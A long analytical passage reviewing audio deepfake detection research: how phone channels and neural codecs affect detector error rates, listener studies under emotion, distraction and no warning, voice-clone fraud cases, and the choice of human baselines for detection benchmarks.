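*ASVspoof 2021* tested detectors on the same speakers and 13 generators as the 2019 test, but sent nearly all the speech, real and fake, over phone systems. Some of the six routes stayed within a local network, and others ran from France to Italy or Singapore. One used a mobile phone and the public network in Spain, where the organisers could not know which codecs the call passed through. Teams had only clean speech for training, although they could compress it themselves.

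Transmission distance made almost no difference to detection, but bandwidth did. Detection was better on routes that kept frequencies up to 8,000 hertz than on those limited to the old phone band, and it was worst over GSM and the Spanish network. It worsened most for the hardest fakes. For A18, a voice conversion system, the median score of the ten best entries rose from about 0.4 without a channel to about 0.7 over GSM and more than 0.8 over the Spanish network, on a scale where 1 means the detector is useless.

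The best entry still had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.32% over all routes, according to UMBC's *ASVspoof 2021: accelerating progress in spoofed and deepfake speech detection*, a dataset summary. The 13 generators supplied roughly equal numbers of fakes, so even if every fake this entry accepted had come from A10, it would have caught more than 80% of A10's output. Listeners could not tell A10 from real people on any of Terblanche and colleagues' channels. The clips and channels differed, so the comparison is not matched, but it suggests that A10 left traces that a phone line did not remove and people could not hear.

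Some of those traces may have had nothing to do with the voice. The 2019 clips have telltale silences at the start and end, which a phone line leaves intact. When the organisers cut the silences from a hidden part of the test, the ten best entries did substantially worse. Even with the silences in place, AASIST made far more errors on this test than on the 2019 one. The speakers and generators were the same, so most of the extra errors probably came from the channel.

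A separate contest covered MP3, M4A and Ogg files, including some encoded in one of these formats and then another. Every entry had an EER above 15%, although the best had stayed below 1% in a preliminary round. The breakdown of the winning entry's errors suggests that something other than compression caused the increase.

| Source of the real recordings | Source of the fakes | EER of the winning entry |
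|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.33% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | All sources | 0.55% |
| 2020 voice-conversion competition | All sources | 16.98% |
| 2018 voice-conversion competition | All sources | 23.39% |

All four rows include every kind of compression. The entry handled compressed fakes from unseen generators when the real speech came from the familiar collection, but it failed when the real speech was new. Low-rate MP3 caused more errors than high-rate MP3, and two rounds of compression caused only slightly more than Ogg alone, but these effects were small compared with that of new real speech.

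### Neural compression

ASVspoof 5 added a neural codec, Encodec, to the usual formats. Encodec was the hardest condition, alone or combined with MP3, followed by the codecs limited to the phone band. Wang and colleagues report minimum detection costs, a measure on which accepting every recording would score 1. Among teams restricted to the challenge's own training data, the best entry scored 0.35 on Encodec speech and the next best 0.55. Among entries that used pre-trained speech models, the top three scored below 0.2 on Encodec speech, and the median for the better half was 0.26. That median was below 0.2 for every other kind of compression.

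*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found the same ordering with different detectors and three other neural codecs. Most of the detectors held up well against noise, did worse with compression, and were especially vulnerable to neural codecs. By contrast, Terblanche and colleagues' listeners accepted more than twice as many of the weaker fakes in a noisy restaurant. The difference is suggestive, but the two studies used different clips and noise levels.

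A minimum cost or an EER for one codec is calculated at the threshold that works best for that codec, so neither measure tells a bank how well a detector would work with a fixed threshold. If neural compression makes all speech look more synthetic, a detector with a fixed threshold will reject many more real callers, even though its EER might barely change.

### The RADAR Challenge

Luong and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of altered audio in 2026. Its final phase had 102,726 clips in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. Just over half were fakes, made with ten current systems including ElevenLabs, Cartesia and OpenAI. The organisers applied a series of alterations to the clips at random. Half the clips went through Opus, MP3 or AAC compression. A fifth received an echo, a fifth background music and a fifth a sound effect, and a tenth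 lost short stretches, as can happen in streaming. Three quarters had some or all of their opening and closing silence cut. Entrants could train on almost any public data, but they did not know every alteration in advance, according to the RADAR Challenge's *Robust Audio Deepfake Recognition under Media Transformations* (2026).

| Entry | EER, development phase (English) | EER, final phase |
|---|---|---|
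| Team C, ranked first | 4.63% | 5.10% |
| Team A, ranked second | 1.27% | 5.67% |
| Team J, ranked third | 16.03% | 8.04% |
| Team B, ranked fourth | 4.46% | 9.05% |
| Baseline | 37.71% | 42.6% |

The abstract gives 22 teams in the final phase, while the body gives 20 and an unranked guest. The paper shows the remaining scores only in a bar chart and gives no median or other exact figure for a typical entry. The baseline, wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, did little better than guessing, although it is nearly perfect on the 2019 ASVspoof data its makers trained it on.

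That collapse can't be attributed to the channel, because the languages, generators and real recordings were also new to the baseline, and the organisers have not published results for each alteration or for the same clips unaltered. The test is also weak evidence about phone calls, since only a tenth of the clips were limited to the phone band and another tenth were reduced to 8,000 measurements a second. None of the alterations used a neural codec, and no people judged the clips.

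### Training on degraded audio

The usual remedy is to train the detector on degraded audio. Engineers apply the same codecs, noise and echo to real and fake recordings and keep the original labels. A detector that relies on a trace the codec erases then makes mistakes during training and learns to use traces that survive. It also stops treating the marks of compression as evidence, because they occur equally often in real and fake recordings. All five leading teams in the compressed-file contest of 2021 did this with media codecs, and four of the five leading open entries in ASVspoof 5 used codecs, noise and echo. This step gave Lin and colleagues' detector its biggest single improvement.

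Some developers train detectors on real speech that they have passed through a neural codec and labelled as fake, because it is an easy substitute for the output of codec language models. A detector trained this way may reject a real person whose call used such a codec. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) raises this problem and proposes training on compressed versions of both real and fake speech, with an extra objective that teaches the detector to represent each recording the same way before and after compression. To measure the problem, the paper applies seven neural codecs to three existing test collections.

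Training of this kind can't restore information that a channel has destroyed. If a generator's only faults lie above 4,000 hertz, an ordinary phone call removes the evidence a detector would need. Luong and colleagues also caution that simulated alterations may not match what phones, messaging apps and social networks do to audio, because much of that processing is proprietary.

Neural codecs also make it less clear which recordings should be labelled fake. Under the ASVspoof 5 rules, a real person's speech remains bona fide even after Encodec has regenerated all of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that vocoder traces may no longer be a reliable sign of a fake, and that the definition of a fake needs to change.

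## Studies of aroused, distracted and unwarned listeners

In nearly all listening experiments so far, people sat calmly, had nothing else to do and knew that some of the voices were fake. A father who picks up the phone and hears his daughter sobbing is listening to a voice full of strong emotion, and he probably feels some himself. He is thinking about what has happened to her, not about how she sounds, and it may never occur to him that the voice could be synthetic. Any of these conditions could affect how well he detects synthetic speech, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

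### Emotion in the voice

Bhatti and colleagues tested a calm and an urgent version of every scam pitch, so their clip-by-clip results give a rough idea of the effect of urgency. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent machine clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. "AI" was the most common answer for three of the four calm human recordings, but for only two of the four urgent ones, with a tie on a third. Urgency seems to have pushed answers towards "human" for both machine and human speech, which would be a change in response bias and not in sensitivity (d′).

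The listeners' explanations fit this pattern, since they described expressive voices as human and flat ones as artificial. But there were only four clips of each kind, and the pattern would disappear if two or three results were different.

The scoring could also explain the study's low accuracy of 37.5% without listeners being worse than chance. Listeners could answer "unsure", and the researchers counted that as a mistake. People who chose "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 37.5% with a d′ of zero, which is close to the d′ in the paper. The two in five listeners who had taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme misjudged 9.6 of the 16 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

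A cloned voice can only frighten someone if the listener hears the fear in it. *A barrier or a booster?* tested how well listeners recognise fear and other emotions in synthetic speech. A broadcasting student read 14 neutral Mandarin sentences, such as "A plane flying in the sky", in happy, sad, angry and frightened voices. A voice conversion model then made synthetic versions that followed the rise and fall of her pitch, and 17 listeners named the emotion in each clip.

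| Emotion | Odds of naming it correctly, human voice compared with synthetic |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 7.7 times as high |
| Anger | 2.4 times as high |
| Sadness | 1.9 times as high |
| Fear | 1.5 times as high (not significant, p = 0.07) |

The researchers suggest that people detect threats so readily that fear survives the distortions of synthesis. With 17 listeners, though, the true ratio for fear could lie anywhere from about 1 to 2.3, so the conversion may have weakened fear somewhat too. It does seem to have weakened fear, the emotion that emergency scams depend on, the least. Listeners were slower to name the emotion in a frightened clone of someone they knew than in one of a stranger. The researchers suspect that a known voice sounding both afraid and slightly wrong unsettles people. They used only one familiar and one unfamiliar voice, so the delay may be specific to those two voices.

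Electrodes also recorded heartbeats. The listeners' average heart rate and two measures of its variation did not differ between human and synthetic voices, or between familiar and unfamiliar clones. These results are weak evidence about emergency calls, because the listeners heard a sentence about a plane, which gave them no reason to be afraid. They also never had to judge whether a voice was synthetic.

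Emotion can also help a fraudster by hiding flaws in a synthetic voice. In earwitness experiments, people recognised a voice less well when its tone had changed, so a father may attribute any oddness in his daughter's voice to her distress.

### Arousal in the listener

In psychology, arousal is a state of heightened alertness, which can be pleasant, like excitement, or unpleasant, like anger or fear. One theory of fraud is that arousal draws people's attention to what they could gain or lose and away from signs of deception. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) tested this theory without using voices.

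The participants, 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 people aged 30 to 40, played a rigged computer game for money. In one version, they first lost a large sum, such as $5, and then won money back in small steps while hearing clapping or a cash register. In another, they won first and then lost bit by bit while hearing boos and buzzers. A calm version had tiny stakes and no sounds. After each of eight rounds, the players looked at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had classed as misleading, and rated how much they believed a claim in it and how likely they were to buy the product.

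Both kinds of arousal made people in both age groups more willing to buy, but neither changed how much they believed the advertisements. If voice fraud works the same way, a frightened person could become more willing to send money without becoming worse at detecting a fake voice.

This result comes only from participants who reported feeling the emotion the game was meant to induce, 52% to 59% of those in the arousing versions. Selecting people after random assignment loses part of the benefit of randomizing, because people who get excited by a game may also be more easily tempted by an advertisement. Unpleasant arousal also covers several emotions that may have different effects. Kircanski and colleagues cite work by Lerner and colleagues in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and fear made them less so. A frightened parent might therefore become more cautious, but it is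 unclear whether that would mean hanging up or paying at once.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether emotion affects detection itself. They recruited American native speakers of English online and analysed responses from 47 of them. Each person listened to 20 clips (five genuine, five wholly synthetic and ten partly synthetic) and marked any stretch that sounded artificial. The fakes came from five open-source systems and ElevenLabs, and the researchers mixed quiet environmental sounds into every clip. Listeners could replay the clips as often as they liked.

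The researchers varied three other things:

- Before each clip, participants saw a picture. Half of them always saw pleasant pictures and the other half always saw unpleasant ones.
- Half of the participants read that they were evaluating a groundbreaking communication technology, and half read that a nefarious actor was targeting the users of their platform.
- A random half of the clips carried a label stating that the clip came from a verified source, whether or not it was genuine.

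None of the three had a significant overall effect on how much of the synthetic speech people marked, while the kind of clip had a far larger effect.

| Speech | Share that listeners marked as synthetic |
|---|---|
| Wholly genuine clips | 3.6% |
| Genuine parts of partly synthetic clips | 11.4% |
| Synthetic parts of partly synthetic clips | 29.3% |
| Wholly synthetic clips | 8.3% |

Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance, but 50% is the wrong comparison because any speech that a listener left unmarked counted as "real". People who marked sparingly would therefore score badly on fakes however good their hearing. Listeners marked more than twice as large a share of the wholly synthetic speech as of the genuine speech, so they did better than guessing, although their detection was poor (d′ of about 0.4) and they leaned very strongly towards "real" (c of about 1.6).

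When Erscoi and Kinnunen combined the listeners' markings, the group classified all five wholly synthetic clips as only partly synthetic. But the listeners gave these clips the worst ratings for sound quality. The researchers conclude that people can sense that something is wrong without acting on it.

The pictures had no significant effect on detection, but this is weak evidence that emotion doesn't matter. People who saw unpleasant pictures marked about four percentage points more of the synthetic speech, with a margin of error of about nine points. The true effect could therefore be large relative to the 19% of synthetic speech that listeners marked overall. The pictures and labels did change how people worked. Those who saw pleasant pictures spent 33 seconds less on each clip and revised their marks less often. The "verified source" label shortened the average time by 32 seconds, although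 it carried no information.

The study also could not isolate the effect of arousal because it had no calm group. The researchers chose all the pictures from the most arousing fifth of a standard collection and compared pleasant arousal with unpleasant arousal. They excluded explicitly graphic images and report no measure of what participants felt.

None of these experiments measured how well strongly frightened people detect synthetic speech. The review by Gohsen and colleagues lists the factors tested in 12 earlier listening studies, and the listener's emotional state is not among them. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers convince parents that their child is in danger, so the effect of strong fear may be hard to measure.

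### Divided attention

Gohsen and colleagues tested whether a second task makes synthetic speech harder to detect. Their 30 participants, aged 20 to 36, judged clips of four newsreaders whose voices they had just heard. They only listened to 24 of the clips, and during another 24 they also watched digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Half did the double task first.

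Accuracy was 68% when participants only listened and 66% when they also did the digit task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the digit task was light. Only 11 of the 30 participants found listening alone easier, while 13 noticed no difference and six found doing both easier. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a real drop of several points.

The average may hide differences between people. Participants' accuracy on fakes varied more widely with the digits on screen (the standard deviation rose from 17 to 24 points), so the task may have hurt some and helped others. Participants' confidence also predicted slightly better whether they were right during the double task than without it.

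In the last part of the experiment, the same people judged eight more clips while watching news footage that did not show the speaker. They were right 75% of the time, significantly more often than in either audio-only condition. The footage gave no clue whether the voice was real, so Gohsen and colleagues suggest that an additional stimulus can improve attention, as some studies of reaction times have found.

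Practice is at least as likely an explanation, because the video clips always came last, after 48 others. Participants had already improved slightly between the two audio conditions, from 65% in whichever they did first to 68% in the second. That gain was not significant, and gains from practice usually shrink over time. Still, testing whether the footage helped would require a group that watched the videos first.

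The digit task also differs from a phone call because participants had one question to answer about the voice, and the distraction was unrelated to the speech. Someone on the phone has to follow what the caller is saying, work out what to do and reply, without having been asked to judge the voice.

### Listeners who had no warning

Malinka and colleagues ran an experiment in which people had to attend to the content of what they heard. They recruited 31 people from their own networks for what they described as a usability test of voice messages. A narrator sent each participant five WhatsApp messages in Czech. Each message made three statements about a country, and the participant replied with the false one. One of the five messages used a clone of the narrator's voice.

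The researchers made the clone with YourTTS, converting a woman's voice into a man's, then removed noise, cut out faults and adjusted the pitch. Twelve people who work with deepfakes rated the clone only 3 out of 5 on average. The researchers played steady noise behind all five messages so that background noise would not give the clone away.

Participants had been asked to report anything out of the ordinary, but nobody did. One person asked to hear the fake message again and then answered the question as usual. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned one recording had poorer quality, but only one described anything typical of a deepfake. About a third said they had been concentrating on the facts and had expected some loss of quality.

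The researchers then revealed that one message was fake and asked which. Twenty-six people picked only the fake, four picked it along with at least one genuine message, and one person missed it. Someone picking one message at random would have been right a fifth of the time.

Malinka and colleagues list the one person in 31 who suspected a fake as an accuracy of 3.2%, next to accuracies of 70% to 80% from earlier studies. The figures aren't comparable, because participants in the earlier studies had to decide whether a clip was fake, whereas Malinka's had to think of the possibility themselves. After the reveal, their task was easier than in most studies, because they knew that one message was fake and could compare it with four genuine ones from the same man. The experiment shows that many people heard a difference and explained it some other way. With so few participants, the true share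 who would spontaneously suspect a fake could be from almost none to about 17%.

The experiment also lacked a group that received five genuine messages, so it has no false-alarm rate and no d′.

In the live interviews by Wenger and colleagues, 14 computer science students each joined a Zoom call with two interviewers, supposedly to discuss voice assistants and privacy. One interviewer spoke normally. The other played clips of a clone of their own voice, made from less than five minutes of speech. All cameras were off, and the researchers told the students this was to protect their privacy. Using the cloned voice, the second interviewer asked how often the student used voice assistants, then asked them to open a website, and then asked for their student ID number.

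All 14 students did everything the synthetic voice asked without hesitating. The real interviewer had told ten of them that the colleague was unwell. After the researchers revealed the deception, four students said that something had seemed off, and the researchers report that none of the four had heard the excuse about the colleague. That division may not be exact, since the paper attributes suspicions to five different people.

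One student said the voice had been "very obviously" fake, but had kept quiet because of experience with other deception studies. Another thought commenting on a person's voice would be insulting. Others trusted the request because it came through the department or because the other interviewer was plainly human. Counting only the people who object during a call therefore underestimates how many notice. But private doubts don't protect a victim who complies. Bhatti and colleagues cite a study by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls even after expressing suspicion.

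The students' compliance is also weak evidence that they would have sent money. Their university's ethics board did not allow the researchers to ask for anything more personal than the ID number, and one student was unconcerned because the information was not very sensitive. Another, though, was glad nobody had asked for a bank account, because they would have given it.

The same paper tests warnings more directly in its online survey of speaker pairs. One version mentioned fake speech in its title and instructions, and the other did not. The warning changed the answers significantly for all but one of the strangers and all but one of the briefly heard speakers. Among the famous speakers, it did so for Donald Trump but not Michelle Obama. Wenger and colleagues interpret this as greater scepticism, but more sceptical listeners might also have rejected more genuine pairs.

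*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closest to a real family scam. The 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in the cloned voice from what appeared to be a trusted number. The study found the cloned voice and trusted number together highly persuasive in getting people to do what the scammer asked. Participants thought the scam would work best in a supposed family emergency, such as a kidnapping, an arrest or a car accident. The only immediate defence they could think of was a codeword agreed in advance.

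Seven recipients are too few to estimate a compliance rate. Even if all seven had complied, the true rate among similar people could be as low as 59%. The design also combines the cloned voice with a trusted number, and someone who sees their sister's name on the phone may believe the call before hearing the voice. Separating the two effects would require calls with the cloned voice from an unknown number and calls with another voice from the trusted number.

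*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) tested 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people with scam calls in naturalistic settings. It compared calls with no warning, a short spoken warning, and a longer one that explained the context. As the title indicates, people paid attention to the warnings. The warnings were about scams, though, so the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed a synthetic voice.

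All of these studies depend on deception, because a participant who knows what the study is about is no longer unwarned. Wenger's students signed a consent form beforehand and received a full explanation afterwards. Malinka's participants learned of the deception in the final questionnaire. Their university's alternative to an ethics board reviewed the plan and required no further steps. Ethical limits also keep the stakes low, so these experiments can show whether suspicion arises during a harmless exchange but not whether it would arise when someone is asked for their savings.

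### Fraud cases and the Biden robocall

Real cases involve higher stakes than experiments can reproduce. Malinka and colleagues describe a finance worker at a multinational firm in Hong Kong who became suspicious after receiving a message about a secret transaction. The worker then joined a video conference with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, was reassured by their familiar faces and voices, and transferred $25 million. Erscoi and Kinnunen cite a news report about a woman who lost $15,000 to a scam that used a clone of her daughter's voice.

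According to Gohsen and colleagues, someone cloned the voices of the newsreaders of the German programme *Tagesschau* in 2023 to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine and Covid-19. Far-right social media channels later did the same with the voice of the journalist Georgina Findlay.

Reported voice-cloning scams cannot give a detection rate, because nobody counts the failed calls. If 100 families report losing money to a cloned voice, criminals may have made 200 such calls or 100,000. Even a full count would not show how many people detected the fake voice, because people also refuse for other reasons, such as having no money to send, finding the request odd, or phoning the relative and finding them at home.

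It is also often unclear whether the voice was synthetic, because few victims record the call, and someone who heard a stranger crying may later decide that it must have been a clone. People who mistake a real relative in trouble for a clone and hang up don't file police reports, so these cases can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Surveys of the public also reach victims who never went to the police. Kircanski and colleagues cite one by the Federal Trade Commission, which found that 10.8% of Americans were victims of financial fraud in 2011. But a survey of losses does not count the people who saw through an attempt. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* found that students who had been defrauded scored higher on gullibility and lower on truth-seeking than other students. As the paper notes, a study done after the event cannot establish whether these traits came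 before the fraud, and being cheated may well change how people answer questions about their own judgment.

New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 robocalls went out in President Biden's cloned voice in January 2024. The number of people they fooled is unknown. Someone who voted anyway may have recognised the fake, hung up after two seconds, or believed it was Biden and ignored his advice not to vote. Someone who stayed at home may never have intended to vote. Unlike a family scam, the call was a recording that listeners could not question, and it gave them no reason to fear for anyone.

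### What happens together in an emergency call

In a call from a supposedly kidnapped daughter, the listener is afraid, knows the voice, hears it over a phone line and has not been warned that it may be synthetic. Each experiment covers only some of these conditions.

| Study | Warned? | Does the listener know the voice? | How the voice arrives | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
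| Erscoi and Kinnunen | Yes | No | Clips online | Speech marked as synthetic |
| Gohsen and colleagues | Yes | Heard briefly beforehand | Laptop loudspeakers | Accuracy |
| Malinka and colleagues | No | From the other messages | WhatsApp messages | Anything odd that people mentioned |
| Wenger and colleagues (interviews) | No | Nine of 14 slightly or not at all | Zoom | Compliance and later comments |
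| *You Creep! It Really Worked!* | No | Relative or friend | Phone, trusted number | Responses and experiences |

Experiments with warned listeners can isolate a cause, but their participants are already listening for fakes. Experiments with unwarned listeners show how rarely people become suspicious without prompting, but they cannot establish whether listeners missed a flaw, explained it away or kept quiet about it.

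Adding the separate effects together would also be unreliable because they can interact. A parent may know exactly how their daughter pronounces an *s*, but a phone line removes much of that sound. Crying changes her voice, which makes it easier for the parent to excuse other differences. If the preliminary results published by CREST hold up, familiarity with a voice might not help at all.

A better experiment could build on the design with pairs of relatives. Half of the recipients, chosen at random, would get a phone request from their real relative, and the other half would get the same request from a clone of their relative's voice. The share who doubted the clone would be the hit rate, and the share who doubted the real person would be the false-alarm rate. Together, these would give a d′ for unwarned people on a real phone line. The request would have to be mild, so the experiment would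 still not test frightened listeners.

Even a parent who hears the flaws may be right not to act on them. The best criterion depends on how likely a fake is and how bad each mistake would be, as in the detection cost function of ASVspoof 5. Suppose a father thinks that one such call in ten is a fraud, and that abandoning his daughter in a real emergency would be five times as bad as losing the money. He should then hang up only if what he hears is more than 9 × 5 = 45 times as likely to come from a fake as from his daughter. With a d′ of 2, much higher than most people achieve with current clones, he would reject only about 18% of fakes, and with a d′ of 0.7 he would reject practically none. Therefore, if most people complied in a real emergency scam, that would not prove that they cannot hear the difference.

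The calculation changes if he can check by ringing his daughter back. If doing so is a hundredth as bad for him as losing the money, he should check unless the voice he hears is more than about 11 times as likely on a genuine call as on a fake one. With a d′ of 2, he would check about 99% of the fake calls and 58% of the genuine ones. A codeword would serve the same purpose when he can't reach her, and it doesn't depend on how good the clone is.

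## Which human baseline a benchmark should use

A human baseline is the human performance with which a benchmark compares a detector. Common-law courts have, in effect, a rule for choosing one. They admit expert testimony only if it could help the judge or jury decide something they couldn't decide unaided. Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, apply this rule to software that compares voices. If a judge listening to the recordings is at least as accurate as the software, the software's output should not be admitted, even if it is more accurate than volunteers or phoneticians.

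Courts have seldom asked for the figures. In 2013 a US federal court rejected expert voice evidence because it considered the jury "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices itself. At a Canadian appeal hearing, a lawyer asked one of Basu's co-authors why the judge couldn't just listen, and cited a study more than ten years old to suggest that software was no better than people. Speaker-recognition software had improved substantially since that study.

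The same reasoning applies to synthetic speech. A benchmark should compare a detector with whoever would make the decision without it, and who that is depends on how the detector is used.

| Baseline | Decision it fits | How it can distort the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average warned listener | A public leaderboard, or clerks who expect some fakes | Flatters the detector if the volunteers are careless or the real deciders know more |
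| Best individuals | Choosing staff for a screening team | Belittles the detector if some of the top scorers were merely lucky |
| Pooled crowd | Fact-checking, where many people can judge one clip | Belittles the detector if one person makes the real decision |
| Trained examiners | Investigations and court evidence | Belittles the detector if only the examiners may decline hard clips |
| People who know the speaker | Family-emergency scams and fake executives | Belittles the detector if it gets one clip and no sample of the real voice |
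| Unwarned listener | Ordinary phone calls | Flatters the detector on fakes and probably belittles it on real calls, which few people doubt |
| Person assisted by a detector | Call centres that show staff a score | Hides the detector's own contribution if nobody tests it alone |

### Average listeners and the best ones

Measuring the average warned listener's accuracy is cheap. Barrington and colleagues paid 300 people $5 each to judge whether voices were real, a total of about $1,500, not counting platform fees and people who failed the attention checks.

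Few listeners may score close to the average. Basu and colleagues cite a test on deliberately difficult pairs of natural recordings, in which individual listeners judged between 10% and 97% of the pairs from two different speakers to be the same person. Some people evidently answered "same speaker" almost every time. Barrington's listeners also differed, with a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points on real voices and 16.7 on clones. However, each judged only about 20 clips of each kind, so chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 points.

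Chance is an even bigger problem when looking for exceptional listeners. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the human recordings and ElevenLabs clones from Lavan's experiments to 172 people aged 18 to 30. Each person heard 20 human recordings and clones of 20 other speakers, once each. Mean accuracy was 54%, and mean sensitivity (d′) was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

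With 20 clips of each kind, a d′ near zero has a standard error of about 0.4. Nearly all of the spread could therefore be luck, and true ability probably had a standard deviation of only about 0.2. Even if all 172 people had been equally good, the luckiest would probably have had a d′ above 1. A benchmark that used that score as "the best human" would be comparing the detector with a result produced by luck.

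Researchers can avoid this by choosing the top scorers on one set of clips and testing them on another. But reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take more than 300 clips of each kind, or roughly four hours per person at the pace of Ivory's participants.

Knowing what makes someone a good listener would help with recruitment, but the evidence is patchy:

- Age matters in some studies. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* found that middle-aged and older adults identified AI speech less well than younger ones. Müller and Choong saw no trend with age, but they analysed only players between 18 and 49.
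- People who are better at hearing emotion in the melody of speech are also better at identifying AI speech, according to the same study of ageing, whatever their hearing ability.
- A familiar accent may help. In Terblanche and colleagues' test, which used English and Scottish voices, people who had grown up in the UK were 1.35 times as likely to be right.
- Skill with faces says little about skill with voices. Ivory and colleagues also tested their participants on AI-generated faces, and the face scores explained only 2% of the variation in the voice scores.

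Hearing loss may affect detection of fake speech less than one would expect. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) tested 80 people in person on manipulated videos, and the 15 hard-of-hearing participants did as well as the 31 hearing ones when only the sound was fake. Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Crowds and juries

Pooling many independent answers greatly improved the results of Mai and colleagues' listeners. A fact-checking site could pool answers from a crowd, but a person answering the phone cannot.

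Voting also doesn't always improve accuracy. The third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Bali, Basu and colleagues, 2024) cites fingerprint research by Tangen and colleagues. When fingerprint experts voted in threes, wrong matches fell from 2.8% to 0%. When novices did, wrong matches rose from 60% to 71%. Voting reinforces whatever most people already think, and most of the novices were wrong about the non-matching prints. The same could happen with good voice clones. If 70% of listeners would accept a particular clone as human, about 78% of three-person votes would accept it.

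Juries confer before they decide, which makes their members' answers less independent. Bali and colleagues cite an experiment on numerical estimates in which people who saw each other's answers became less accurate on average and more confident. Their own study aimed to test 30 conferring groups of 12 people, giving each group up to 105 minutes on Zoom to judge 12 pairs of recordings. At the AUD 40 that paid participants received, 30 full groups would cost AUD 14,400 and cover only those 12 pairs.

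Researchers can also make a crowd look more accurate than it is by adjusting its answers afterwards. Bali and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues, who averaged listeners' ratings of clips shorter than two seconds and then calibrated the averages. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is uninformative, the crowd scored 0.43 and an older speaker-recognition system scored 0.74. No judge or juror could calibrate their own impressions against the correct answers. In the first part of the project, where people judged pairs alone and nobody adjusted their answers, every listener did worse than the software.

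### Trained examiners

The best evidence for expert listeners comes from studies of natural voices. Basu and colleagues cite two studies in which forensic practitioners compared voices by combining careful listening with acoustic measurements. The practitioners made as many errors as the software in one study and had a lower equal error rate than the software in the other. Ordinary listeners did worse than the software on similar material.

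A low error rate can depend on which cases the examiners agree to decide. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recounts the history of "voiceprints", charts of a voice that examiners compared largely by eye. In a test that resembled forensic work and required an answer each time, examiners wrongly matched about 6% of voices from different people and wrongly rejected about 13% of true matches. A later survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners reported corresponding rates of 0.31% and 0.53%, but the examiners had reached a decision in only 34.8% of the comparisons and may have set aside the hard ones.

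A detector that must judge every clip will compare poorly with examiners who can decline some. A benchmark can correct for this by letting the detector decline the same share of clips or by requiring both to judge every clip.

Nobody appears to have published a test of forensic examiners or audio engineers on current voice clones. The nearest results are weak. Linguists did slightly better than other listeners in Terblanche and colleagues' experiment, but the difference was not significant. In Müller and Choong's game, players who gave themselves the top rating for IT skill had a median accuracy of 72%, against about 67% for everyone else, but IT skill is not the same as listening expertise.

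Lavan and colleagues suggest that musicians and phoneticians may be better at detecting cloned voices, but they did not test this. *Enhanced voice recognition in musicians* (Sletcher, Moro and Steeves, 2025) found that musicians recognised newly learned natural voices better than non-musicians did, and that the advantage was larger with more years of training. It is unknown whether this skill extends to detecting synthetic speech. A short course is unlikely to turn volunteers into experts. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but not their judgments.

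Even a professional laboratory may not have an established method to test. The University of Warwick project description *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* says that forensic laboratories lack robust ways to detect voice clones, especially across accents.

Error rates also don't measure whether an expert witness can explain a result in court. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) reports that no court has accepted a deep-learning detector as decisive evidence, because an expert witness can't explain how it reached its result or answer questions about it. A human examiner who makes more errors than a detector may still be more useful in court.

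### Friends, surprised listeners and assisted staff

For scams that imitate a relative, the human baseline should come from listeners who know the speaker, even though this requires getting consent from someone in each listener's life, then recording them and cloning their voice. For a fair comparison, the detector should also get genuine recordings of the claimed speaker, as speaker-verification software does. Otherwise the results mix the ability to detect synthetic speech with familiarity with the speaker's voice.

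Testing unwarned listeners also takes many people, because each gives only one usable answer. Estimating a rate to within five percentage points can take about 385 people, and about another 385 to hear the genuine voice. Comparing unwarned listeners with a detector also favours the detector on fakes, because the software checks every clip for synthesis and the listeners do not.

For a bank that plans to show staff a detector's score, the most relevant human baseline is how well people perform when they can see that score. In an experiment by Matějka and colleagues, which Basu and colleagues cite, ten listeners saw the score of a speaker-recognition system they knew well before they decided whether two voices matched. Only one of the ten made fewer errors than the system did alone. A study that compared only assisted and unassisted listeners could have reported that the software helped and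 missed that most listeners did worse than the software alone. Studies of assisted listeners therefore need to test people alone, the detector alone, and both together.

### What VIPBench and published guidance offer

VIPBench, by Tang and Groh, includes a human baseline for individual listeners, although it concerns who is speaking, not whether a voice is synthetic. Among the 806 listeners who judged at least ten pairs, the average listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73% of pairs. The best model agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, a higher rate than 72% of the listeners achieved.

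This baseline measures how typical a listener is, which suits a benchmark meant to predict human perception. It would not suit a detection benchmark, because a listener who correctly rejected a clone that most people accepted would lose points.

The claim that the model beat 72% of listeners is also less impressive than it sounds. Listeners' agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about what chance would produce if all listeners were equally typical and each judged 15 pairs. In that case, a model only six points above the average would beat about 70% of them.

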